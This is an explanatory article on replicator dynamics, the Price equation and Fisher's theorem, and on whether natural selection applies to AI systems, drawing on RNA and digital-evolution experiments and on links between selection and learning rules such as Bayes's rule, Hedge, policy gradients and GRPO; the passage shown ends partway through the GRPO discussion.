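# Replicator dynamics and whether they apply to AI systems

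## What is replicator dynamics, and what does it require?

Replicator dynamics is a mathematical description of how the make-up of a population changes when some members leave more copies than others. A replicator is anything whose structure recurs in the copies made from it, such as a gene, a bacterium or a computer file. Replicator dynamics is part of evolutionary game theory, a field that biologists and economists share, and it expresses the core of Darwin's natural selection in one equation. A type's share of the population grows if it multiplies faster than the average and shrinks if it multiplies more slowly.

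This process shaped the living world, and since 2023 philosophers and scientists have argued over whether it will also shape artificial intelligence. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Harris (2026) expects a form of evolution to emerge as AI systems take over more of the design of their successors.

A modern AI model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that training adjusts until the network performs well. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, producing new weights that mostly resemble the old ones and a model that behaves somewhat differently. An agent is a model with instructions, memory and tools, such as a web browser, that let it carry out a task over many steps.

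### The replicator equation

In this theory, a type's fitness is the expected number of copies it leaves per generation, not its health or strength. An organism with an even chance of leaving no offspring or ten has a fitness of five. Where generations overlap, fitness is the growth rate instead. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) shows why with two kinds of cell that reproduce by splitting in two. Kind A splits every day and kind B every second day. Each cell leaves exactly two offspring, but A's numbers double daily while B's grow by a factor of about 1.41, so A takes over.

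A type's population share is the fraction of the population that belongs to it. The equation for how shares change comes from two mathematicians, Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. Their derivation takes a few lines. Suppose type $i$ has $n_i$ members and grows at the rate $f_i$, so that $dn_i/dt = f_i n_i$. Its share is $x_i = n_i/N$, where $N$ is the size of the whole population. The whole population then grows at the mean rate $\bar f = \sum_j x_j f_j$, and differentiating the fraction $n_i/N$ gives

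$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f).$$

The rate of change of a type's share equals the share times the margin by which the type's fitness exceeds the mean. The same absolute fitness can therefore mean growth among weak competitors and decline among strong ones. For a population that reproduces in separate generations, the corresponding rule for the next generation's share $x_i'$ is

$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f}.$$

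If a type with fitness 1.1 starts at 1% of a population whose other members have fitness 1.0, the mean fitness is 1.001, and after one generation the type's share is 0.01 × 1.1 / 1.001, or about 1.1%. The gain is only a tenth of a percentage point, but it compounds, because the ratio of the fitter type to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation.

| Generation | Share of the fitter type |
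|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 48 | about 50% |
| 72 | 91% |
| 96 | about 99% |

The odds are even when $1.1^t = 99$, at $t \approx 48$, and reach 99 to 1 at $t \approx 96$. These results depend only on the ratio of the two fitnesses, so fitnesses of 0.55 and 0.5 would produce the same table, even though the population would be heading for extinction.

The calculation is idealised. According to Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, the simplest version assumes a large population, exact copying, no mutation and no arrivals from outside. Chance matters a great deal while a type is rare. If the number of offspring varies randomly around its mean, following a Poisson distribution, a lineage that starts with one individual of fitness 1.1 dies out about 82% of the time.

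### When fitness depends on the shares

In the example, each type had a constant fitness. Taylor and Jonker considered a more general case, in which a type's fitness depends on which other types are present and how common they are. Biologists call this frequency dependence, and it changes the possible outcomes of selection.

The standard illustration is the Hawk–Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed in 1973 and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) sets out in full. Two animals contest a resource worth $V$ units of fitness. A Hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury that costs $C$, with $C$ larger than $V$. A Dove retreats from any fight. Two Hawks get $(V-C)/2$ each on average, a Hawk that meets a Dove gets $V$ and leaves the Dove nothing, and two Doves share the resource at $V/2$ each. If Hawks have the share $h$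 and animals meet at random, subtracting the Doves' average payoff from the Hawks' leaves $(V - hC)/2$, and the replicator equation becomes

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = h(1-h)\,\frac{V - hC}{2}.$$

Hawks spread while their share is below $V/C$ and decline when it is above, so their share settles at $V/C$ and both types remain. With $V = 2$ and $C = 4$, the population ends up half Hawks and half Doves.

Selection can lower a population's average payoff even though at every step it favours the type that is doing better. In a population of Doves, everyone gets 1. The first Hawk gets 2, so Hawks multiply until they make up half the population, when Hawks and Doves both average 0.5, half of what the Doves got originally. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors always do better than the cooperators around them, so the cooperators disappear, and the remaining defectors do worse than a population of cooperators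 would.

The population also does not always come to rest. Maynard Smith and Price had proposed a test for a resting point, which they based on whether any small group with a different mix of types does worse than the rest. A mix that passes this test is called an evolutionarily stable state. Taylor and Jonker proved that, apart from some borderline cases, a population in continuous time returns to such a state after a small disturbance. A population with separate generations may not return, because each generation's correction can overshoot. Taylor and Jonker also gave a game with three strategies in which the shares can circle indefinitely around a point they never reach.

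### Conditions for selection

The equation assumes that there are types, that copies belong to the same type as their originals, and that types multiply at different rates. The geneticist Lewontin (1970) had already stated these assumptions as three principles in *The Units of Selection*. Individuals in a population differ (variation). Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heritable fitness). Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve as long as all three principles hold.

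Lewontin's list leaves out some things that people associate with Darwin. It does not require a struggle over scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use and one divides faster, its share of the population grows, so selection occurs even though neither strain harms the other. Lewontin also did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and allowed that it might be cultural. Variation does not have to be random either. Godfrey-Smith counts a process as Darwinian even when variation is biased towards useful variants, though selection then explains less of the result.

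Lewontin's third principle, that fitness must be heritable, is too strict. Suppose that tall individuals leave more offspring in one generation, that height is heritable, and that height makes no difference to reproduction in the next generation. Fitness is not heritable in this case, yet the population has grown taller. In a later essay, which he reprinted in 1985, Lewontin instead required the traits themselves to be heritable, meaning that offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. Godfrey-Smith concludes that selection does not need replicators in the strict sense of things that pass on their structure with high fidelity, because a resemblance somewhat better than chance can be enough. Loose resemblance may still limit how far a population can evolve, since copying errors can wipe out the gains from selection.

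The entity that gets copied can differ from the entity that interacts with the environment. Richard Dawkins distinguished replicators, which are copied, from the vehicles that carry them, which for most genes are organisms. David Hull refined the idea of a vehicle in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* reports that Hull's term "interactor" covers an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that makes some replicators multiply more than others. When a hare escapes a predator, the hare is the interactor and its genes are the replicators that gain. One entity can also fill both roles, as a bare molecule that copies itself does. For an AI system, the file of weights and the agent at work on a task are candidates for different roles.

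### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The replicator equation tracks each type's share of the population. Often we want to know the average of some trait instead, such as height or speed, and copying may be inexact. In the early 1970s, George Price found an equation that handles trait averages and inexact copying. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it as follows.

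Let each type $i$ have a share $x_i$ and a trait value $z_i$, so that the population average is $\bar z = \sum x_i z_i$. Let $x_i'$ be the fraction of the next population that descends from type $i$, which is $x_i f_i/\bar f$ as before, and let $z_i'$ be the average trait value among those descendants. The change in the average is $\Delta\bar z = \sum x_i' z_i' - \sum x_i z_i$. Subtracting and adding $\sum x_i' z_i$ splits this into two parts:

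$$\Delta \bar z = \sum (x_i' - x_i)\,z_i + \sum x_i'\,(z_i' - z_i).$$

In statistical notation, with Cov for covariance, E for the average over the present population and $\Delta z_i$ for $z_i' - z_i$, the same equation reads

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, z)}{\bar f} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(f\,\Delta z)}{\bar f}.$$

The first term is the effect of selection. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second term is the effect of transmission. It is the average difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. It includes the effects of mutation and anything else that makes descendants differ from their ancestors.

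The two terms can cancel, and then Lewontin's conditions hold but no evolution occurs. Godfrey-Smith's chapter describes such a case with two large and two small individuals. In a similar example, the large individuals have size 2 and the small ones size 1. One large parent leaves one large offspring, and the other leaves one large and one small. One small parent leaves one small offspring, and the other leaves none. Large parents have left three of the four offspring, so selection alone would have raised the average size from 1.5 to 1.75. But one of those three is small, so transmission lowers the average by 0.25, and the new generation again has two large and two small individuals.

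The Price equation is true of any two populations linked by descent. For this reason, the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and his co-author Roger Highfield call it the equivalent of a tautology, which can fool people into thinking they have built a model. Frank, who had used the word himself, accepts it but answers that identities are useful when they separate things worth separating. Both sides have a point. The equation accounts exactly for a change from one generation to the next, but in general it cannot project the change any further, because someone has to measure or assume the covariance in the following generation. A forecast needs a model with definite assumptions, such as the replicator equation. Even then the fitness values are inputs, and *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019) points out that neither equation supplies reasons for choosing them.

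Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" of 1930 follows if the trait in question is fitness itself. Suppose that each type has a constant fitness and that there is no mutation. Offspring then have the same fitness as their parents and the transmission term vanishes. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so

$$\Delta \bar f = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\bar f} \ge 0.$$

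Mean fitness never falls, and it rises only as long as the types present differ in fitness. In the example with fitnesses of 1.1 and 1.0, it climbs from 1.001 towards 1.1, fastest when the two types are about equally common.

Both suppositions matter. Harris, who derives the theorem in this form, adds that most mutations in organisms reduce fitness, so a real population ends up where the gain in fitness from selection balances the loss from mutation. The other supposition fails whenever fitness depends on the shares. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) expresses the rate of change of mean fitness in continuous time as the variance in fitness plus a second term, the average rate at which the types' own fitnesses are changing. In the Hawk–Dove game, the second term is negative and outweighs the first, which is why the average payoff could fall by half while the fitter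 type spread.

Fisher probably never meant to claim that populations get fitter overall. Price argued in 1972 that the theorem concerns only the part of the change in fitness that natural selection causes directly, and this is now the usual reading among mathematical population geneticists. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, points to Fisher's 1941 protest that he had never written about the evolution of mean fitness. An argument that AI systems must become fitter over time because Fisher proved it would therefore rest on a misreading, whether or not AI systems meet the theorem's conditions.

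### Neutrality about material

No term in any of these equations refers to genes, cells or chemistry. Price wrote that his mathematics applied "not only to genetical selection but to selection in general". Lewontin held that any entities in nature with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. Taylor and Jonker did not require reproduction. Their equation covers populations in which successful individuals have more offspring, but also populations in which nobody has offspring and individuals switch to whatever strategy is doing well. Researchers have used a later version that includes mutation, the replicator–mutator equation, in population genetics and to study language learning and economic behaviour, according to *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025).

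The mathematics is general enough to describe things that do not evolve by natural selection. In his 2026 article, Frank shows that the Price equation is a case of the ordinary product rule for differences, and that economists use the same algebra to split a wage gap into its components. Nobody concludes from this that wage gaps evolve by natural selection. The mathematics fits AI systems as well as it fits bacteria, which removes the objection that only living things can evolve. Whether a given collection of AI systems does evolve depends on what copies itself or is copied, how closely the copies resemble the original, and whether the differences between them affect how many more copies follow.

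### Limits of the equation

The replicator equation only redistributes shares among the types already present. A type's share is a factor in its own rate of change, so a share of zero stays at zero. In the worked example, the population ends up almost entirely at fitness 1.1, and a type with fitness 1.2 never appears. The botanist Hugo de Vries complained in 1906 that natural selection was "only a sieve", which is true of this equation.

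The replicator–mutator equation lets types turn into one another, with a table of probabilities $Q_{ij}$ that a copy of type $j$ comes out as type $i$:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j Q_{ij}\,f_j\,x_j - \bar f\,x_i.$$

A type can now increase from zero. But whoever writes the equation still has to list the possible types in advance, so it cannot be used to determine under what conditions evolution keeps producing new forms indefinitely.

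Selection does help produce new things indirectly, because making one step common makes the next more likely. Godfrey-Smith rejects a strict division in which mutation explains origins and selection explains only what becomes common. Suppose the population in the example has a million members, and a further improvement works only in the fitter type and arises in one copy in a million. At the start, when the fitter type has 10,000 members, the improvement appears in it about once in a hundred generations. When the fitter type has reached 99% of the population, the improvement appears about once a generation.

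Rising fitness also does not imply progress or greater complexity. Fitness measures how many copies a type leaves, and a type can leave more by being cleverer or sturdier, but also by being smaller, easier to copy or better at exploiting its neighbours. Differences in fitness do guarantee that the types' shares of the population change. Baez proved that, whatever the fitness functions, the variance in fitness equals the square of the speed at which the shares change, on a suitable measure of distance between populations. The direction of change depends on which types leave more copies at the time, not on any later benefit. If a simple type has a fitness of 1.1 and an elaborate one has 1.0, the simple type goes from 1% to 99% of the population in the same 96 generations.

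## Does selection work on things that are not alive?

Selection works on things that are not alive. Molecular biologists demonstrated this with RNA in 1967, and researchers have done so several times with computer programs since the early 1990s. In every case, though, people built the environment in which the copying happened, choosing what made the copies, where errors came from and how old copies were removed. How far a result extends to AI systems depends on how much of it came from those choices.

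### RNA in a test tube

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. Its genome is a strand of RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, and an enzyme called a replicase copies the strand inside the bacterium. In *An extracellular Darwinian experiment with a self-duplicating nucleic acid molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) copied the viral RNA outside bacteria. They mixed it with purified replicase and the chemical building blocks of RNA, allowed time for copying, and then moved a small sample into a tube of fresh replicase and building blocks. They made 74 such transfers.

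Inside a bacterium, the viral RNA has to carry working genes or the virus cannot spread. In the tube, the genes were useless, and shorter strands took less time to copy. Mills and colleagues had reason to expect that strands without the unneeded stretches would take over, and they did. Copying sped up, and by the 74th transfer the strands had lost 83% of the original genome. According to Liu's review *Protein engineering*, the shortened molecule multiplied 15 times as fast as its ancestor.

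According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost all three of its genes but kept the sequence that the replicase must recognise to copy it. Selection also favoured other traits when Spiegelman's group changed the conditions. After 25 transfers with a little ethidium bromide, a dye that hinders the copying of RNA, they had a strand with three single-letter changes and better resistance to the dye. Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969) made one of RNA's four building blocks so scarce that an earlier variant multiplied at a quarter of its normal rate, and after ten transfers they had a new variant.

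The variation in these experiments came from the replicase's copying errors, and nobody picked out the winning strands. But the replicase came from a virus, so the experiments still depended partly on biology. Strictly speaking, the RNA did not replicate itself, as *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* notes, but selection does not require self-replication.

The results can depend heavily on the enzyme. *In vitro characterisation of the MS2 RNA polymerase complex reveals host factors* reports that Qβ replicase produces short, fast-multiplying RNA even with no RNA in the tube to copy, but that the replicase of MS2, another bacterial virus, did not under the same conditions.

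### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the ecologist Thomas Ray described an experiment that used no biological material. He wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and placed it in a block of computer memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The program ran on Tierra, a simulated computer Ray had designed for the purpose. To multiply, a program needed memory for its copies and processor time to run its instructions. Ray compared the memory to living space and the processor time to energy.

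Programs in Tierra took short turns at the processor. When the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began to delete programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that made errors moved up the queue. Tierra also deliberately introduced faults. It flipped roughly one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that a program copied, flipped bits elsewhere in memory at a lower rate, and occasionally carried out an instruction slightly wrongly. A program's fitness was the number of copies it made before the reaper deleted it, with no separate score for good performance.

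Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. Programs in Tierra find their own parts by searching for short marker patterns. The original program marked its end with 1110 and its copying routine with 1100, so a single flipped bit could turn the copying routine's marker into the end marker. A program with this fault measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and its offspring contained only the first 45, without the copying routine. The offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs read and run each other's code, though not overwrite it. When the short program searched for a copying routine, it found a neighbour's and ran it to copy itself.

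Some programs then evolved resistance to the parasites. The 45-instruction parasite could coexist indefinitely with the original program, but when Ray placed it among programs of a 79-instruction type, it reproduced a little and then died out. Later a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could live alongside the resistant type. Other programs, called "hyper-parasites", evolved to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite kept control of the parasite's processor and reset its records of location and length, so the parasite then spent its processor time copying the hyper-parasite. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction.

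Ray had not written any of these relationships into the system. They are frequency-dependent, like the Hawk–Dove game, because a parasite multiplies only while there are hosts nearby. Once a community was complex enough, parasites also created variation by copying inaccurately, which moved pieces of code around, and evolution continued even without the deliberate faults.

However, program size depended heavily on how Ray set Tierra to divide processor time. Short programs did better when every program got equal turns, while long ones did better when turns increased faster than program length. The University of Delaware's Messenger reported that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor, while the largest had over 23,000.

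Two of Ray's reasons for using a simulated computer are relevant to AI. The first was safety, since programs that evolved in the machine code of real computers might spread like computer viruses and be hard to eradicate. The second was that such programs might not evolve much, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code produces a program that does not work. Ray therefore gave Tierra only 32 instructions, and used markers instead of numerical addresses so that a small change would not send a program to the wrong place.

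### Avida

Spiegelman's RNA became simpler, and so did many of the programs in Tierra. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested whether selection among programs could also build something complicated. The experiments used Avida, a platform that the physicist Christoph Adami had started after reading about Tierra. In *Digital Evolution*, a news feature from the same year, Adami called Tierra a proof of concept and said he had wanted a system as suitable for experiments as a culture of bacteria.

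Lenski and colleagues started each population with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program. It had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and 35 did nothing. Programs received processor time in proportion to their length, and they could multiply that time by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The hardest of these, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which outputs a 0 where both strings have a 1 and a 1 everywhere else. Performing EQU takes at least five NANDs in the right arrangement.

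Each of the two easiest functions doubled a program's processor time, and EQU multiplied it by 32. Since the rewards multiplied together, a program that performed all nine functions got about 34 million ($2^{25}$) times as much processor time as one of equal length that performed none.

After about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations, 23 of the 50 populations had evolved EQU. The researchers then changed which functions earned a reward:

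| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All but one or two of the simpler ones (36 combinations) | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

EQU evolved in at least one population under each of the 36 combinations, so no particular simpler function was necessary. But EQU never appeared when none of the simpler functions were rewarded, even though those populations went through an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded. Without rewards for the simpler functions, selection didn't keep them long enough for EQU to build on them.

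In one population, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, 35 of which were necessary for the function. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions. The mutation just before EQU appeared had destroyed the NAND function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When Lenski and colleagues reversed that mutation, the program lost EQU, so the harmful mutation had been necessary for EQU to appear.

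Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps, which is a good answer to anyone who doubts that mutation and selection can produce complex features. But the researchers still decided what to reward in Avida. The programs evolved many different ways of doing what was rewarded, taking between 51 and 721 mutational steps. Without the rewards, selection would still have operated, but it would have favoured whichever programs copied themselves most efficiently.

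### Replicators from random programs

Tierra and Avida both began with a program that someone had written to copy itself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, instead started with random bytes and gave the system no measure of success. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 bytes each and treated every string as a program in an extended version of Brainfuck, a language with very few commands. Ten of the 256 possible bytes were instructions. At each step the computer joined two strings end to end, ran the result as a single program, and separated the halves again. Because the instructions could copy and change bytes anywhere on the joined string, programs rewrote themselves and each other.

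In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. A typical one was a loop that copied one byte at a time into the other half of the string. Each new copy overwrote another program, which is how programs disappeared.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that replicators arose mainly because programs modified each other, and only to a small extent through random mutation or a lucky starting soup. When they stopped the runs after 128 rounds, replicators had taken over in only 3 of 1,000, so replicators were rarely present at the start. When they switched off mutation and fixed the pairings in advance, replicators still took over in about half of the runs.

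Two of them have since revised that claim. The original team could detect a replicator only after it had taken over, when the soup suddenly became easy to compress. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test to detect a single replicator by running it for several generations against random data. They could then compare the interacting soup with programs drawn at random.

| Method | Programs tested, on average, before the first replicator |
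|---|---|
| Random strings, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random strings, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one more useful byte value favoured | 94,000 |

Interaction outperformed blind sampling by a factor of about six, but sampling with a simple adjustment outperformed interaction by a factor of ten or more. The sampling method replaces whole programs, but random mutation with the best mix of bytes also found replicators faster than the soup did, even when it changed only one byte in 200 at a time. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that John Koza had already used random search to find self-replicating programs in the language Lisp.

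Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is necessary for a replicator to spread through the soup, but not for one to appear. This fits the replicator equation, in which a type with a share of zero stays at zero, so something other than selection has to produce the first replicator. Their conclusion changes the account of how the first replicator arose in the 2024 soup. It does not weaken the evidence for selection, because a program that copies itself over its neighbours increases its share.

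The chance of a first replicator arising depends heavily on the programming language. In one version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction but can express any computation, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw a replicator arise. The shortest they could write by hand took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. When they planted one in the soup, it often took over quickly, so selection could operate in SUBLEQ once a replicator existed.

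The same team also tested 16-byte programs using the instruction set of a real processor, the Zilog Z80. Replicators appeared that copied themselves through the processor's stack, a temporary storage area. Others that used the processor's block-copy instructions later displaced them. Ray's worry that real machine code is too brittle to evolve was therefore too general, at least for very short programs. But the programs ran in an emulator that redirected every out-of-range memory address to a valid one, so random code could not fail by using an invalid address.

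### Language models as the source of variation

In the newest of these experiments, a language model writes the programs. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs called warriors share a simulated memory of about 8,000 cells. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash while it keeps running. Warriors are hard to improve by random mutation, because most random changes produce code that does nothing useful. Here, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, made the changes. It received a short manual for the warriors' language and a request to alter a given warrior in ways that might improve it.

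A separate algorithm selected the warriors. It ran each new one in simulated battles and kept it if it scored higher than the stored warrior with the most similar behaviour. The score rewarded a warrior for surviving and for being the only survivor.

On average, a warrior that the model wrote without evolution beat 1.7% of 294 human-written warriors. Eight such attempts together beat 22.1%. The researchers also evolved a specialist against each human warrior, with 1,000 rounds of alteration and testing. Together, the specialists beat 89.1% of the human warriors and beat or tied 96.3%, but a single specialist beat or tied only 27.9% on average. The gap between 22.1% and 89.1% does not measure the effect of selection alone, because the evolved set also had far more attempts.

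Kumar and colleagues then changed the goal each round, so that a new warrior had to beat the champions of earlier rounds. The method is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, the idea that organisms must keep adapting just to hold their place against others that are also adapting. Over successive rounds, the new champions beat or tied a growing share of human-written warriors they had not faced before. Across 96 separate runs, the champions also became more alike in behaviour, though not in code, but this trend was so weak that it was visible only in the statistics.

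Warriors that faced only the latest champion often formed cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When warriors faced ten earlier champions instead, there were 77% fewer of these cycles.

Godfrey-Smith's point about biased variation applies here, since a language model generates sensible changes and so leaves less of the improvement to selection than in Tierra. The model also makes evolution practical in code where random mutation would mostly fail. But only short programs in a game varied and left successors. The model itself did not evolve, because its weights stayed the same throughout.

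### What carries over to deployed AI systems

The five experiments differ in which parts of the process people supplied.

| Experiment | What makes the copies | Source of variation | How types disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiegelman's RNA | Enzyme from the virus | The enzyme's errors | Researchers discard most of each tube |
| Tierra | The programs | Mostly faults that the simulator adds | The reaper deletes them |
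| Avida | The programs | Copying errors at rates the researchers set | Offspring replace neighbours |
| Random soup (2024) | The programs, once a replicator exists | Programs rewriting each other, plus optional mutation | Other programs overwrite them |
| Digital Red Queen | The search algorithm | Edits by a language model | Higher-scoring warriors replace them |

Tierra, Avida and the random soup show that selection can occur in software. Unlike the rain in a weather model, this selection actually happens. When a program in Tierra copies itself, the computer's memory holds two copies, and the second uses processor time that other programs would have had. The programs literally meet Lewontin's three conditions. The emergence of parasites and resistance also shows that the results can surprise the person who built the system.

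These experiments don't show that selection is under way among AI systems in use, because the researchers set up their systems so that the conditions for selection would hold. In Tierra, any program that executed the right instructions received memory and processor time for each of its offspring. An AI model doesn't automatically get hardware for its copies. Computers also normally copy files without error, which is why Ray and Lenski's team had to add mistakes. Any heritable differences between AI systems would have to come from another source, such as fine-tuning. The SUBLEQ result also suggests that we can't infer what will evolve in a system from what it can compute, since SUBLEQ can express every possible program but never produced a replicator from a random start.

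Kumar and colleagues think language-model systems will probably begin to show Red Queen dynamics as more of them are deployed and interact. They did not study that setting, so this is a conjecture. Testing it would require following AI systems outside the laboratory to see whether they also meet Lewontin's conditions.

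## Is training an AI system already a form of selection?

Some methods for training AI systems follow the replicator equation, exactly or approximately. They raise the probability of whatever does better than average and lower the probability of the rest. The equation's population shares are here probabilities inside a single learner, so training can match the mathematics of selection even though no AI system leaves copies.

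### Bayes's rule

The simplest example is Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. It takes the prior probability of each hypothesis, multiplies it by the likelihood (the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true), and divides by the overall probability of the evidence:

$$P(H_i \mid E) = P(H_i)\,\frac{P(E \mid H_i)}{P(E)}.$$

Harper (2009) pointed out in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* that this has the same form as the replicator equation for separate generations. Iacovacci (2026) says in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* that Cosma Shalizi independently noticed this in 2009.

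Suppose a coin is either fair or biased, a biased coin lands heads 80% of the time, and we give the biased hypothesis a probability of 10%. We then flip the coin and it lands heads. The overall probability of heads was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53, so the probability of the biased hypothesis rises to 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.53, or about 15%. The same calculation gives the new population share of a type that starts at 10% and has a fitness of 0.8 among competitors with a fitness of 0.5.

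| Replicator equation | Bayes's rule | Value for the biased coin |
|---|---|---|
| Population share | Prior probability | 10% |
| Fitness | Likelihood | 0.8 |
| Mean fitness | Overall probability of the evidence | 0.53 |
| Share in the next generation | Posterior probability | about 15% |

A second head takes the biased hypothesis to 22%. Every head multiplies its odds by 1.6, the ratio of the two likelihoods.

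Harper treats Bayesian inference as a special case of the replicator equation, because the likelihood of a hypothesis does not depend on how probable the other hypotheses are, whereas fitness can depend on every type's share of the population, as it does in the Hawk–Dove game. Iacovacci adds that the two match only for selection without mutation in an infinite population, since the replicator–mutator equation cannot be written as a Bayesian update.

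### Learning from rewards

The method of multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, is a way to learn which of several actions to choose over repeated rounds. After each round, it multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\eta u}$, where $u$ is the action's latest payoff and $\eta$ is a learning rate, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. This is the replicator equation for separate generations, with $e^{\eta u}$ as the fitness. With a learning rate of 0.1 and two actions that pay 1 and 0, the odds of the better action grow by a factor of about 1.105 per round, so its probability rises from 1% to 50% in about 46 rounds. As the learning rate shrinks, the process approaches the continuous-time replicator equation.

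Hedge requires the learner to know what every action would have paid, including the actions not taken. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points to a theorem about a less demanding rule, Cross learning, which the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in 1997. In Cross learning, a player who takes action $a$ and gets a payoff $u_a$ between 0 and 1 raises that action's probability $p_a$ by $\theta u_a(1-p_a)$, where $\theta$ is a small step size, and scales down the other probabilities to compensate. Averaged over the actions the player might have taken, the change in $p_a$ is

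$$\theta\Big[p_a u_a(1-p_a) - \sum_{b\neq a} p_b u_b\,p_a\Big] = \theta\,p_a\,(u_a - \bar u),$$

where $\bar u$ is the average payoff. The right-hand side is the replicator equation again. A single player's probabilities jump about from round to round, but with small steps the jumps average out.

### When a policy gradient matches

Most reinforcement learning with neural networks uses a policy gradient. A policy is a set of probabilities for the actions available in a situation. The network gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. A policy-gradient method adjusts the network in the direction that increases the expected reward most steeply.

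Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, worked out how this differs from the replicator equation in the simplest case, a single situation with a separately adjustable score $y_a$ for each action. Writing $\pi_a$ for the action's probability, the two rules are

$$\text{replicator:}\quad \frac{dy_a}{dt} = u_a - \bar u, \qquad \text{policy gradient:}\quad \frac{dy_a}{dt} = \pi_a\,(u_a - \bar u).$$

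The extra factor $\pi_a$ arises because the learner normally updates an action's score only when it takes that action, and it seldom takes improbable ones. With two actions, both rules move probability towards the better one, but the policy gradient is much slower when the better one is rare. At the same learning rate, it takes about twelve times as long to raise the better action's probability from 1% to 50%.

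The delay hurts performance when conditions change. Hennes and colleagues had learners play matching pennies, trying to match an opponent who showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time of the switch, the policy-gradient learner had almost stopped playing tails, and it was slow to start again afterwards. Its regret, meaning its shortfall against the best single action in hindsight, grew with the length of the game, while Hedge's stayed nearly constant. Adding a third action that always lost made the policy-gradient learner's regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

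Their remedy, neural replicator dynamics, leaves out the extra factor and is identical to Hedge in the single-situation case. But Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) showed in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that a learner seeing only the results of its own actions has to give rare actions extra weight when it tries them, which makes its updates noisier.

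A softmax policy follows the replicator equation when each action has its own score, the steps are small, the updates are averaged over many samples, and each score changes by the action's advantage over the mean. The last condition holds for the natural gradient, which measures step size by the change in probabilities rather than scores, but not for the ordinary policy gradient. In a large network, the same weights affect the scores of many actions in many situations, so even the natural gradient follows the replicator equation only approximately.

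### Loss of diverse answers

Developers now use reinforcement learning to make language models better at mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to a question, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more probable. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average reward for the answers to the same question.

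Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare GRPO to natural selection. They sort a model's possible answers to a question into a small number of recurring methods and derive an equation for the methods' probabilities. For plain GRPO, the equation contains the extra factor that Hennes and colleagues had found. The replicator equation itself appears only if training also penalises each step for moving away from the current probabilities. (The penalty that developers more often use keeps the model close to where it started.)

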